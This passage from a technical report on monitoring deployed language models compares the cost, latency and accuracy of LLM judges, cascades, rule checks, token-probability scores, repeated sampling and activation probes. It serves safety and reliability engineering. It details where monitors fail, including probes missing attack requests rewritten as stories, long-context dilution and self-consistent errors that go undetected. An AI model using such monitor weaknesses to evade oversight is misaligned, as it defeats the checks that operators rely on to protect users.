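Without a cascade, the judge screens every interaction, which could double the cost of the service if the judge is about as capable as the model it monitors (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind, 2026). The judge has to read nearly everything the assistant read, plus the answer. A smaller judge reduces the added cost, but it can still be substantial. Anthropic found that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen traffic for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost.

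Google has since put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In its tests, a probe that passed uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. By the cascade formula, the probe passed on at most 2% of cases. Kramár and colleagues give only relative costs, so their figures do not show what share of Google's computing goes to monitoring.

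OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reasons about whether content complies with a written safety policy. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute. That share is probably not typical, because OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and heavier checking and adjusts them later. To limit compute use and delay, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide what Safety Reasoner should assess, and sometimes runs the assessment asynchronously.

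OpenAI's 16% is a share of total compute, while Anthropic's 23.7% is the classifiers' compute relative to running the model without them. If OpenAI's total consists of the models and their safety checks, the checks added 16/84, or about 19%, to the compute used by the models. On that assumption, OpenAI's peak was a little below the overhead of Anthropic's first system.

Falling prices have not made monitoring a negligible expense for these companies, partly because they monitor more. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI began checking all the work the model did with tools for external customers, looking for signs that the model itself was misbehaving. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this comes "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

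### Two kinds of delay

Latency in monitoring can mean added delay, which is the extra time a customer waits because of a check, or detection delay, which is the time between a failure and the operator learning of it. An asynchronous metric has no added delay. An inline filter may add only a fifth of a second but still have a detection delay of a week if nobody looks at what it blocks.

The delay a judge adds depends mostly on how much it writes, because a model can process many input tokens at once but writes its output one token at a time. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured a small model with 1.7 billion parameters on a current Nvidia chip. It wrote about 523 tokens a second, so a 14-token verdict took 26.8 milliseconds and four verdicts on one long answer took 107 milliseconds. These times exclude reading the input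 and sending data over the network. Manohararajah and Thangarasa are designing a competing chip, and they estimate that careful tuning of the Nvidia system would roughly halve their chip's advantage.

At the same speed, a *HalluJudge* verdict with its explanation (85 tokens) would take about 160 ms to generate, and the 500 to 660 output tokens from the study's most elaborate prompt would take 1.0 to 1.3 seconds. Larger judges generate text more slowly. Input therefore accounts for most of the cost and output for most of the delay, so an inline judge should return only a label. The company can request explanations later for flagged answers only.

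### Parallel checks and streaming

Suppose the assistant's answers must pass three checks that take 20, 60 and 160 ms. Running them one after another adds 240 ms, while running them in parallel adds only 160 ms, the time of the slowest check. Sequential checks save money only when an early check blocks an answer, so that the later ones don't have to run. If 1% of answers are blocked, this avoids at most 1% of the later checks, which is rarely worth the extra delay. Running stages in sequence makes more sense in a cascade, because most answers never need the second stage.

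Checks on the customer's question can run while the model writes its answer. They add no delay if they finish before the first words are due to appear, but the company wastes some computing whenever it discards an answer.

Most chat services stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. A check that needs the complete answer would leave the customer with an empty screen until the model finishes. The alternative is to score the text in chunks. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a filtering package, uses 200-token chunks by default. A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes two seconds to fill one. Chunks of 50 tokens would cut the wait to half a second but quadruple the number of checks.

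The operator can also show each token immediately and check the text shortly afterward. Cunningham and colleagues do this, scoring batches of tokens as Claude writes and blocking the rest of the answer after a flag. Customers hardly wait, but they may read some bad text before the answer is blocked. That may be tolerable for a long set of dangerous instructions, which is of little use when incomplete. This method suits the support assistant less well, because a few words are enough to give a customer the wrong return period.

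Scoring in chunks also costs more. If the judge rereads the 3,000 tokens of passages and conversation for each of four chunks, input costs about four times as much. Suppliers reduce this cost by caching text they have already processed, for which OpenAI charges a tenth or less of the normal input price. Groundedness is harder to score in chunks than toxicity, because a claim can begin in one chunk and end in the next.

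### Why the slowest answers matter

Median delay doesn't show how often customers face long waits. Suppose a groundedness check has a median delay of 150 ms and a 95th percentile of two seconds, so 5% of checks take longer than two seconds. Most customers won't notice the typical delay, but at a million answers a day, 50,000 will be delayed by more than two seconds. If slow checks occur independently, about 23% of conversations with five answers will include at least one such delay (1 − 0.95⁵).

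Running checks in parallel makes long delays more common, because the answer has to wait for the slowest check. If each of four independent checks takes more than two seconds 5% of the time, about 19% of answers (1 − 0.95⁴) wait more than two seconds. The share is lower if the checks slow down together, as they may when a supplier is busy.

Median latency alone can make a cascade look fast. If the first stage takes 30 ms, the second takes 500 ms, and 10% of answers go on to the second, the median is 30 ms but the 95th percentile is 530 ms.

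*HalluJudge* reports no delays to compare with these. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues used token counts as a proxy for computing time, to exclude variation such as network delays. Token counts allow a fair comparison between prompts, but that variation still affects an inline judge, so an operator using one should time the complete check on its own traffic at the busiest hour.

Operators usually set a time limit on inline checks and must decide what to do with answers whose checks don't finish in time. If the support company sets the limit at the 95th percentile of check times and lets late answers through, 5% of answers go unchecked, so even a perfect judge would catch only about 95% of failures. The real figure may be lower, since long answers take longer to check and contain more claims that could be wrong. Withholding every late answer would avoid this, but it would block 50,000 answers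 a day, nearly all of them acceptable. The company should probably let late answers to ordinary questions through and score them afterwards, but for refunds it should wait for the check to finish.

### How soon the operator learns of a failure

Detection delay includes waiting for the metric to run, for enough failures to accumulate to stand out from chance, and for somebody to look at the results. The delay was about three days for OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

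Suppose a faulty page raises the support assistant's failure rate from 1% to 3% at nine on a Monday morning. If the company scores its traffic in a nightly batch and employees read the results at nine the next day, the fault will have caused 20,000 extra bad answers by then. If the company instead scores a 1% sample continuously, about 417 answers an hour, flagged failures would rise from roughly four an hour to twelve or thirteen, and someone watching the dashboard could notice within a few hours.

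If the company used the third-generation Pro model to judge all its traffic, Google's batch discount would save about $3,500 a day. On a 1% sample, the discount would save $35 a day, which is too little to justify learning about the fault a day late.

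## Scores from rules, token probabilities and repeated answers

Using a judge to produce scores is often expensive. The support company can also apply fixed rules to its log, use the probabilities the model calculated while writing, or have the model answer the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Rules are the cheapest of these methods, and repeated answers are the most expensive, sometimes more so than a judge.

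### Rules for single answers

A rule is a short program that takes an answer, a tool call or a conversation and returns pass or fail. A format check, for example, tests whether a refund form the assistant filled in contains an order number, an amount and a currency. A refusal count searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and reports the share of answers that contain one. The count depends on exact wording, so if a new version of the model starts writing "That's outside what I can do", the count drops to nearly zero even though the assistant refuses as often as before.

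Pattern matching for personal data searches for strings with a known shape. To find card numbers, the program looks for 13 to 19 digits in a row and applies the Luhn checksum, which card issuers build into their numbers. The program doubles every second digit from the right, adds up all the resulting digits and tests whether the total is divisible by ten. One in ten random digit strings passes, so if the company's order numbers have 16 digits and appear in 200,000 answers a day, the check will wrongly flag about 20,000 answers unless the program also looks up each flagged number in the order database. Names are harder to find because they have no fixed shape, and pattern matching can't distinguish a customer called Rose from the colour rose in a product description.

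These checks are fast. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed a pattern-based check for sensitive data at about 240 microseconds on average, and under 500 microseconds for 99% of runs. A check on tool calls took about 110 microseconds. The test used a dummy in place of the language model, so the times cover only the checks. Checking a million answers for sensitive data would take about four minutes of one processor's time.

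### Checking tool calls before they run

Rules work particularly well on tool calls, because the file or order that a call refers to either exists or doesn't. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) built such a check in *StateMirror* for coding agents, which are models that edit and run software through tools. A coding agent may try to open a file that doesn't exist or import a function that a package doesn't contain. Among 120,801 tool calls by one agent, the researchers confirmed 9,595 with errors of this kind, or about 8%.

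StateMirror checks each call in four steps:

1. It converts the proposed call into a standard form.
2. It extracts the conditions that must hold for the call to work, such as "the file reproduce.py exists in this folder".
3. It tests each condition against the current files, packages and tool definitions, without running the call.
4. It reports every false condition by name. If it cannot determine whether a condition holds, it lets the call pass.

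Shan and colleagues compared it with three judges on 2,508 calls that people had labelled. The false positive rates below follow from their counts.

| Checker | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision | Median delay | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 72% | 6% | 94% | 1.5 ms | 307 ms |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 53% | 30% | 69% | 17.7 s | 54.0 s |
| Kimi K3 | 45% | 17% | 77% | 16.8 s | 62.9 s |
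| Codex 5.6 Sol | 54% | 39% | 64% | 14.5 s | 28.5 s |

Although StateMirror's median delay was short, one check in 20 took longer than 307 ms and the slowest took 11.7 seconds, so an inline version would still need a time limit. The judges were also at a disadvantage because they received a condensed description of the files, while StateMirror could inspect the files themselves. The comparison therefore reflects StateMirror's access to the live system as much as its use of rules.

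The precision of 94% also depends on the test set, in which 56% of the calls were bad. If 8% were bad, as in the agent's ordinary logs, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give a precision of about 52%. The actual precision on ordinary calls is probably higher, because Shan and colleagues drew their acceptable calls from ones that had looked like failures, and ordinary calls should cause fewer false alarms.

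StateMirror missed 390 of the 1,401 bad calls. In most cases it had failed to extract the relevant condition from the code or command. Searching imported files more deeply raised sensitivity only from 72.2% to 72.7% and increased the 95th-percentile delay from 307 to 823 ms. Most false alarms concerned files that did not exist yet but would be created by the call itself or an earlier step.

In 79 live tasks, StateMirror's warnings cut the agent's running time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%, so the check saved more than it used. The support company could check refunds in a similar way, by confirming that the order exists, that it belongs to this customer, that the amount is no higher than the price paid, and that nobody has already refunded the order.

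### Rules about the order of events

Some failures appear only in the order of events. For example, a refund call can be valid but still wrong because the assistant never checked whether the purchase was eligible. Runtime verification, a branch of software engineering, deals with such cases by using a program called a monitor to check a system's events against formally stated rules as they happen. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that this suits language models because a monitor needs only their observable behaviour, and nobody can verify their internal reasoning in advance.

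The rule for refunds could be:

Always: if the assistant refunds order x, an earlier event has confirmed that order x is eligible.

The monitor keeps a list of orders that have passed an eligibility check. If the assistant tries to issue a refund for an order that isn't on the list, the monitor reports a violation or blocks the call. A rule such as "the assistant eventually transfers a customer who asks for a person" is harder to check, because the transfer could still happen as long as the conversation is open. The company has to add a deadline, such as two turns.

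A formal rule gives the same verdict every time, and a second program can confirm it. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a formal method as one whose verdicts can be confirmed this way. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) compared its own monitor with an independent program, MonPoly, on 18 logs of medical-evacuation missions, and both flagged exactly the same six points in time. The monitor took microseconds per event, excluding time spent on the language model and the network.

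Judges are less dependable here. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), judges tested on artificial event logs became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart, the number of rules grew, and each step contained more facts. A long support conversation has all three features.

The work is in writing the rules. A language model can translate them from ordinary English, but Ferrando warns that someone has to check the translation. Translation also takes time. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that checks agents against written specifications, took 4.38 seconds per log on average. A single language-model call for translation took up 92.5% of that, and the rule check took 0.27 seconds. An operator can store the translation and reuse it.

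Enforcing a rule can take longer than checking it. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent handling ordinary retail and airline tasks took 480 seconds on average with enforcement and 333 seconds without, an increase of 44%.

### What rules miss

Rules catch only failures that somebody anticipated, in the forms they expected. None of the rules so far would catch the assistant that tells a customer they have 60 days to return headphones when the policy says 30, because the answer is well formed, contains no personal data and involves no tool call. The company could write a rule that compares the number before "days" in answers about returns with the current policy. That rule would catch "60 days" but miss "two months", and it would wrongly flag "We cannot accept orders more than 60 days old."

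Within those limits, rules do well on all five criteria. Their reference data is in the log or the company's own databases, they cost almost nothing to run, and most finish in milliseconds. Each flag shows which condition was broken, so the person on duty knows what to fix. Rules are accurate for structured data such as order numbers and tool calls, but poor at checking meaning. The company should run every rule it can state precisely, inline and on all traffic, and use other metrics for the content of the answers.

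### Perplexity and entropy

Token probabilities add almost no cost, because the model has already calculated them to write the answer. The operator needs access to them, which many suppliers withhold. For an answer of T tokens, the usual score starts from the average negative log-probability:

U = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

Perplexity is e^U. It equals 1 if the model gave every token it wrote a probability of 1, and it rises as the tokens become less likely.

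Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability at one position, over every token v that could have come next:

H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

Suppose the assistant writes "You have 60 days." as five tokens, counting the full stop. At the third position, the model gave "60" a probability of 0.50, "30" 0.40 and "14" 0.10. Assume there was only one possible token at every other position.

| Token | Probability | −ln p | Entropy at this position |
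|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| have | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| days | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| . | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average | | 0.22 | 0.41 |

The perplexity is e^0.22, or about 1.24. Both columns show the most uncertainty at the number, where the model was choosing between return periods, but the average hides this. If the assistant adds a polite closing sentence of 15 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, perplexity falls to 1.10 while the claim about 60 days stays the same. An operator may therefore prefer the lowest probability in the answer, or the highest entropy, to the average.

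Perplexity also changes with wording. If the answer starts with "Customers" (probability 0.05) instead of "You" (0.80), and the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises from 1.24 to 2.17 although the claim is identical. A threshold between the two values would flag only the "Customers" version.

The more serious problem is that a confident model can be wrong. If the search component retrieves last year's returns page, the model may give "60" a probability of 0.99 because that number is on the page. Perplexity then drops to 1.09, and the wrong answer scores better than when the model was unsure. Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write each token, not whether the answer matches the current policy.

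Tan, Sun and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They gave four open-weight models trivia and science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all the samples repeated the same wrong answer. Scores from token probabilities separated the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.86, depending on the model and dataset. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.46 to 0.63, which in several cases is no better than chance.

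A related score is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is true. It needs one extra call and reached 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, which is still weak but better than the ordinary probability score in six of the eight comparisons.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that companies without access to a closed model's probabilities use a separate open-weight model to calculate the entropy of its answer. This measures how predictable the text is to the open-weight model, so it may not reflect the closed model's uncertainty about the return period at all.

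Token probabilities therefore take little compute and are available immediately, but they are not accurate enough to block answers. They are also hard to interpret. The person on duty can't act on a perplexity of 1.24, although highlighting the uncertain "60" would help. Token probabilities are best used to choose which answers to send to a scorer that needs more compute. An operator can also track them over time to detect changes in the model.

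### A score from word frequencies

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, propose a score that works even without token probabilities. It uses the rank of each token, meaning its place in a list ordered from most to least frequent. In text from six models, the frequency of a token closely followed a formula known from human language:

f(r) = C / (r + q)^s

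Here r is the rank, and C, q and s are constants fitted to the text. The score compares a token's rank in the answer with its rank in a large sample of Wikipedia. For example, "phosphorylation" ranks about 45,000th in Wikipedia, so if it is the third most frequent token in a short passage, its deviation is log₂(45,000/3), or nearly 14 bits. Unsupported names and rare terms tend to have large deviations.

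The program needs no graphics chip and takes about 2.6 microseconds per token. At 100 tokens an answer, the support assistant would need about 260 seconds of processor time a day. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin estimate that the score is up to 100,000 times faster to compute than methods that sample repeated answers, but that its AUROC is about 0.15 lower (roughly 0.58 against 0.75).

For that comparison, the researchers timed only their own program. They estimated the other methods' times by multiplying the time for one answer by the number of samples, and they took those methods' AUROCs from the original papers. The reported time for their program also excludes the step in which another program finds the names in the text. Including that step raises the time per passage from 0.139 ms to 10.5 ms and reduces the speed advantage to about 1,900 times, which is still large enough to support the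 conclusion about speed.

The main obstacle is accuracy. On a benchmark of news summaries, the score reached an AUROC of 0.646 for detecting names that did not appear in the article, but it could not distinguish reasoning errors from correct text. On questions about science, politics and psychology from another benchmark, its AUROC was 0.42 to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. It would also miss the support assistant's mistake, because "30" and "60" are both ordinary numbers.

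Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend the score as the first stage of a cascade. In a preliminary test on the news summaries, sending 10% of cases to an expensive detector kept most of that detector's accuracy. This probably would not work for the support company. If the scores of good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.58 means that a threshold that sends 10% of good answers to the second stage sends only about 16% of bad ones. The other 84% would never reach the second stage, and choosing 10% of answers at random would do almost as well.

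### Asking the model again

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again. Sampling methods therefore generate several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits two earlier works with the main versions of this approach, SelfCheckGPT (2023) and semantic entropy. A 2024 paper showed that semantic entropy could detect some invented answers, including on new kinds of question.

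SelfCheckGPT scores the answer that the customer received. The operator samples k more answers with some randomness, then checks whether each one supports or contradicts each sentence of the original. A sentence's score can be the share of samples that fail to support it.

Semantic entropy scores the spread of the samples:

1. Generate k answers to the same prompt.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. The standard test puts two answers in one group if each implies the other, according to a small model trained to recognise implication.
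3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, p(c).
4. Compute H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c) over the groups.

Suppose k = 10, and six samples say 30 days, three say 60 and one says 14, all in different words. The grouping removes the differences in wording, which had distorted perplexity, and leaves three groups:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

Semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten answers matched and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. If the customer was told 60 days, seven of the ten samples fail to support the claim, so the SelfCheckGPT score is 0.7. If the customer was told 30 days, the score is 0.4. Semantic entropy is 0.90 in both cases because it measures the model's uncertainty about the question and doesn't depend on which answer the customer received.

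The grouping step can fail unnoticed. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a version that converts each answer into a list of numbers and groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75. This works across languages, but it may group two sentences that differ only in "30" and "60", which would hide the disagreement that matters. A version in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sorts 25 samples by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy of those three shares. The entropy is 0 whenever all 25 samples fall in the same category, so an operator should also check whether they support or contradict the claim.

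### What repeated answers cost

With k = 10, the model writes 11 answers instead of one, so generation costs 11 times as much without caching. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, an answer with 3,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens costs $0.007, so ten repeats for each of a million answers a day would cost $70,000. The repeats share the same prompt, and caching it at a tenth of the input price lowers the total to about $16,000 a day, not including the cost of grouping the answers. A judge running on the same model costs $6,850 a day.

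The delay doesn't have to grow by the same factor. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin calculate that five samples turn a four-second answer into 20 seconds of checking, but this assumes the samples run one after another. If they run in parallel, the customer waits roughly as long as the slowest sample, plus the time for grouping. For a chat assistant, that still about doubles the wait. An assistant with tools also needs a safeguard to keep repeated runs from issuing the refund again.

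To reduce the cost, the company could resample only the fact it wants to check, by asking the model for the return period alone and sampling ten three-token replies. With caching, that costs about $0.0063 per answer, slightly less than one judgement. However, this tests a new question, and the model may give the return period more reliably when asked directly than when mentioning it in passing. Probes trained to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations don't need repeated answers.

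### Errors that repeat

Repeated sampling detects an error only if the model's answers vary. If the model gives the same wrong answer with probability q each time, the chance that all k samples repeat it is q^k. For q = 0.5 and k = 10, that is about 0.1%, so at least one sample will almost always differ. The chance rises to 35% for q = 0.9 and to 90% for q = 0.99, as when the search component has retrieved the old returns page. With q = 0.99, raising k to 25 lowers the chance only to 78% and costs two and a half times as much.

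In the tests by Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The second result is partly true by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which all the samples agreed, and agreement means low entropy. More worryingly, as model size increased from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the errors that varied became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. If this continues in larger models, sampling will catch a shrinking share of errors.

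A second model can help, since different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. However, those models answered from memory. Two models given the same outdated returns page would probably both answer "60 days", so for the support assistant it may be more useful to reword the question and search again, which might retrieve a different page.

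Disagreement can also be harmless. A customer who asks which headphones suit running may get ten different and equally good recommendations. Semantic entropy will then be high although nothing is wrong.

### Recent comparisons

Newer tests give lower scores than the roughly 0.75 that Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin quote from the original papers. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.595, and approximations of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.579. Combining semantic entropy with 30 other signals raised the AUROC to 0.825 in the best run. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that their effectiveness depended on the task and the model. It also found that gathering evidence, such as extra answers, often accounts for most of a detector's cost.

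*HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that spends nearly all its running time generating answers, a step that semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT also need. The detector samples ten answers per question and uses the model's activations for each to build a matrix of how the answers relate to one another inside the model. Its score combines the matrix's determinant, the largest amplification of a small disturbance from one generation step to the next, and a penalty for numerical instability. The theory behind the score is shaky, because the error bound falls as the determinant grows in the paper's main text but rises in its appendix. Calculating the score takes less than 1 ms per question, so a faster formula would save almost no time.

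Zeng and colleagues also report sensitivity at low false positive rates, which is more useful to an operator than the AUROC. The table gives the range across five open-weight models on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers written from supplied documents.

| Detector | Answers generated for scoring | Sensitivity at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None beyond the original | 41% to 55% |
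| SelfCheckGPT | 10 | 41% to 54% |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 42% to 52% |
| HalluGuard | 10 | 51% to 64% |

With ten extra answers, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT did not clearly outperform perplexity on this benchmark. HalluGuard did better, but a second table in the paper lists different results, up to 69%, for some of the same models.

All these sensitivities may be too high. For one model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.66 and a sensitivity of 49%, but two bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC would give a sensitivity of about 15%. Even at 50% sensitivity, only 5,000 of the support company's 54,500 daily flags would be real failures, a precision of 9%. The five models include GPT-2, from 2019, and Llama 2, from 2023. Li and colleagues and Tan and colleagues also used open-weight models, so these results may not hold for the larger models that companies now rent.

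Repeated answers need no reference data, and the simplest versions need only the model's text. They are fairly easy to interpret because the person on duty can read the conflicting answers. But they cost more than a judge, delay the answer and miss errors caused by an outdated document. The support company should keep them for a small asynchronous sample, or for single facts where a mistake would be expensive, and should never treat agreement among the answers as evidence that they are correct.

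## Scores from probes and small classifiers

Rules miss errors of meaning, while token probabilities and repeated answers miss confident mistakes. The support company can also train a scorer on labelled examples of good and bad answers. The scorer could be a probe, which uses a language model's internal activations, or a text classifier, a small model that uses only the words.

### How a probe works

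A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers for that token, several thousand long in a mid-sized model. These numbers are the activations. They carry information about the text so far, such as whether a request concerns an attack, and a weighted sum can often extract it. For token j, a linear probe calculates:

s(j) = w · h(j) + b

p(j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(j)))

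Here h(j) is the list of activations at one chosen layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The second line converts the score s into a probability. A developer runs labelled texts through the model, saves the activations, and finds the values of w and b that bring the probabilities closest to the labels.

A probe adds almost no compute because it uses activations the model has already produced. A model with 14 billion parameters performs about 28 billion operations per token, and a probe that reads 5,120 activation values adds about 10,000. But a company that rents its model can't run such a probe unless the supplier offers it.

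### From token scores to one answer score

The operator needs one score for the whole text, so a rule has to combine the token scores. One rule uses the highest value of a moving average, m(j) = 0.5 × s(j) + 0.5 × m(j−1), where s(j) is the score of token j and m(j) is the average at that token. If harmless tokens score −2 and the ten tokens of a dangerous instruction score 4, the text scores about 4.

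| Text | Mean | Highest moving average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, 10 of them dangerous | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 500 tokens, 10 of them dangerous | −1.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 500 harmless tokens, one of which scores 4 by accident | −2.0 | 1.0 | 4 |

The mean shows the failure in the short text but barely shows it in the long one, because 490 harmless tokens outweigh the ten dangerous ones. The maximum detects both failures but also flags the accident. A moving average with a threshold of 2 classifies all three cases correctly here. Very long texts, though, are much more likely to contain several harmless tokens in a row that score high.

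### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The probes that Kramár and colleagues built to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash had this problem with long texts. Such requests can closely resemble questions from security staff and students. The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. It had no very long prompts, because training on them takes a lot of computation.

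The researchers chose the thresholds on a separate validation set and deliberately made the test set different from both the training and validation sets. For example, the ordinary prompts in the validation set were unrelated to coding, while those in the test set were all about coding. The researchers also tested prompts padded with whole code repositories, many of them close to a million tokens long, with the attack request before, after or among the files.

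| Scorer | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean probe missed nearly every long attack. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it spreads the weight over the whole text, and it missed 88% of long attacks. The moving average found the long attacks but wrongly flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The version the researchers selected takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also solved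 the problem, but took 22 times as much compute.

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted language model. The main results table gives a weighted error of 2.64% for the probe, 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. This measure counts wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt ten times as much as missing an attack. One caption in the paper describes the probes as better than language models, but the table doesn't support this for the larger models. Whether the probe or Flash missed more attacks depended on how the attacks were disguised. When another model rewrote them as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. When the researchers used publicly known tricks, such as adding a special string of characters to the request, the probe missed 2% and Flash 9%.

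The cascade of probe and Flash had the lowest error. In it, Flash decides only the cases where the probe's score is neither very high nor very low. Kramár and colleagues report that Flash decides about 8% of cases in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. They also report that the cascade costs a fiftieth as much as Flash, which implies a share of 2%, so the cost figure probably describes thresholds that send fewer cases to Flash. Given the wide margins of error, the evidence that the cascade saves money is much stronger than the evidence that it has a lower error than Flash.

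### Probes for invented facts

A probe can also estimate semantic entropy without the repeated answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained theirs in four steps:

1. The model answers a question, and the developer saves the activations at the last token of the question or near the end of the answer.
2. The model answers ten more times, and a program calculates the semantic entropy of those answers.
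3. A cut-off divides the questions into high and low entropy.
4. The developer fits a linear probe that predicts "high" or "low" from the saved activations.

Training the probe requires no correct answers, so the support company could use its customers' own questions. The probe can also score a question before the model starts writing. On kinds of question absent from training, these probes scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher in AUROC than probes trained on correctness labels, depending on the model, but lower than semantic entropy itself.

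Probes trained to predict semantic entropy probably share its blind spot for confident errors. When Kossen and colleagues gave the model a passage containing the answer, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's score fell too. This is correct if the passage is right, but if the passage were an outdated returns page, the probe would give a low uncertainty score to a wrong answer.

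Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is writing. They used about 25,000 answers for training, and a larger model with web search labelled each name, date or citation as supported or not. The probe scores every token, and an item's score is the highest among its tokens, because the error in "born in 2002" may be only in the last digits.

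On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe detected invented items, such as names and dates, with an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also adjusts the model's layers reached 0.90, and semantic entropy reached 0.71. At a false positive rate of 10%, the better probe found 72% of the invented items. The false positive rate applies to each item, so an answer with five correct names and dates would have a 41% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent.

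Errors in the labels also make these figures less trustworthy. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items. In a test where the model stopped answering whenever the probe's score was too high, a meaningful reduction in invented answers also removed about half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues judge the reliability "insufficient for production deployment". Their probes also check answers against facts about the world rather than against the retrieved passages, and agreement with the passages matters more to the support company.

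### Grounding probes that read another model

A company that rents its model can still use a probe by running a second model. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) call this second model the observer in *Grounding Probes*. It reads the retrieved passages, the question and the finished answer, but generates no text. The probe averages the observer's activations over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, reduces the average to 512 numbers and calculates the probability that the answer contains something unsupported.

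The researchers trained it on 15,090 labelled answers from RAGTruth and tested it on 2,700 others. They compared it with LettuceDetect, a small text classifier that marks unsupported words. The times are averages on an Nvidia A100 chip.

| Scorer | AUROC | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, 150 million parameters | 0.840 | 53 ms |
| LettuceDetect, 396 million parameters | 0.864 | 81 ms |
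| Probe on a 3-billion-parameter observer | 0.879 | 60 ms |
| Probe on a 7-billion-parameter observer | 0.884 | 119 ms |
| Probe on a 14-billion-parameter observer | 0.894 | 198 ms |

Averaging the scores of the larger LettuceDetect and the largest observer's probe raised the AUROC to 0.924. Running the two in parallel should take 198 ms, but in a trial with two chips in one machine, parallel checks took 1.33 times as long as the slower scorer alone. At this ratio, the pair would take about 263 ms, only slightly less than the 279 ms for running them one after the other. Pairing LettuceDetect with the smallest observer would take about 108 ms in parallel or 141 ms one after the other, with an AUROC of 0.915.

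Asking the same observers directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.73. This suggests that a small model's activations can contain more usable information than its stated verdict. Rathmayr and colleagues used a single untuned prompt, so the result doesn't show that a well-prompted judge would be worse.

The probe's performance depends more on the kind of text than on which model wrote it. Leaving one of the six answer-writing models out of the training changed the AUROC by at most about 0.02, although all six date from 2023. On dialogue from another benchmark, the AUROC fell to between 0.68 and 0.80, so the probe may also do worse on support conversations. Because the probe averages over the answer, one wrong number in a long reply may go undetected, as in the earlier example.

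### Small text classifiers
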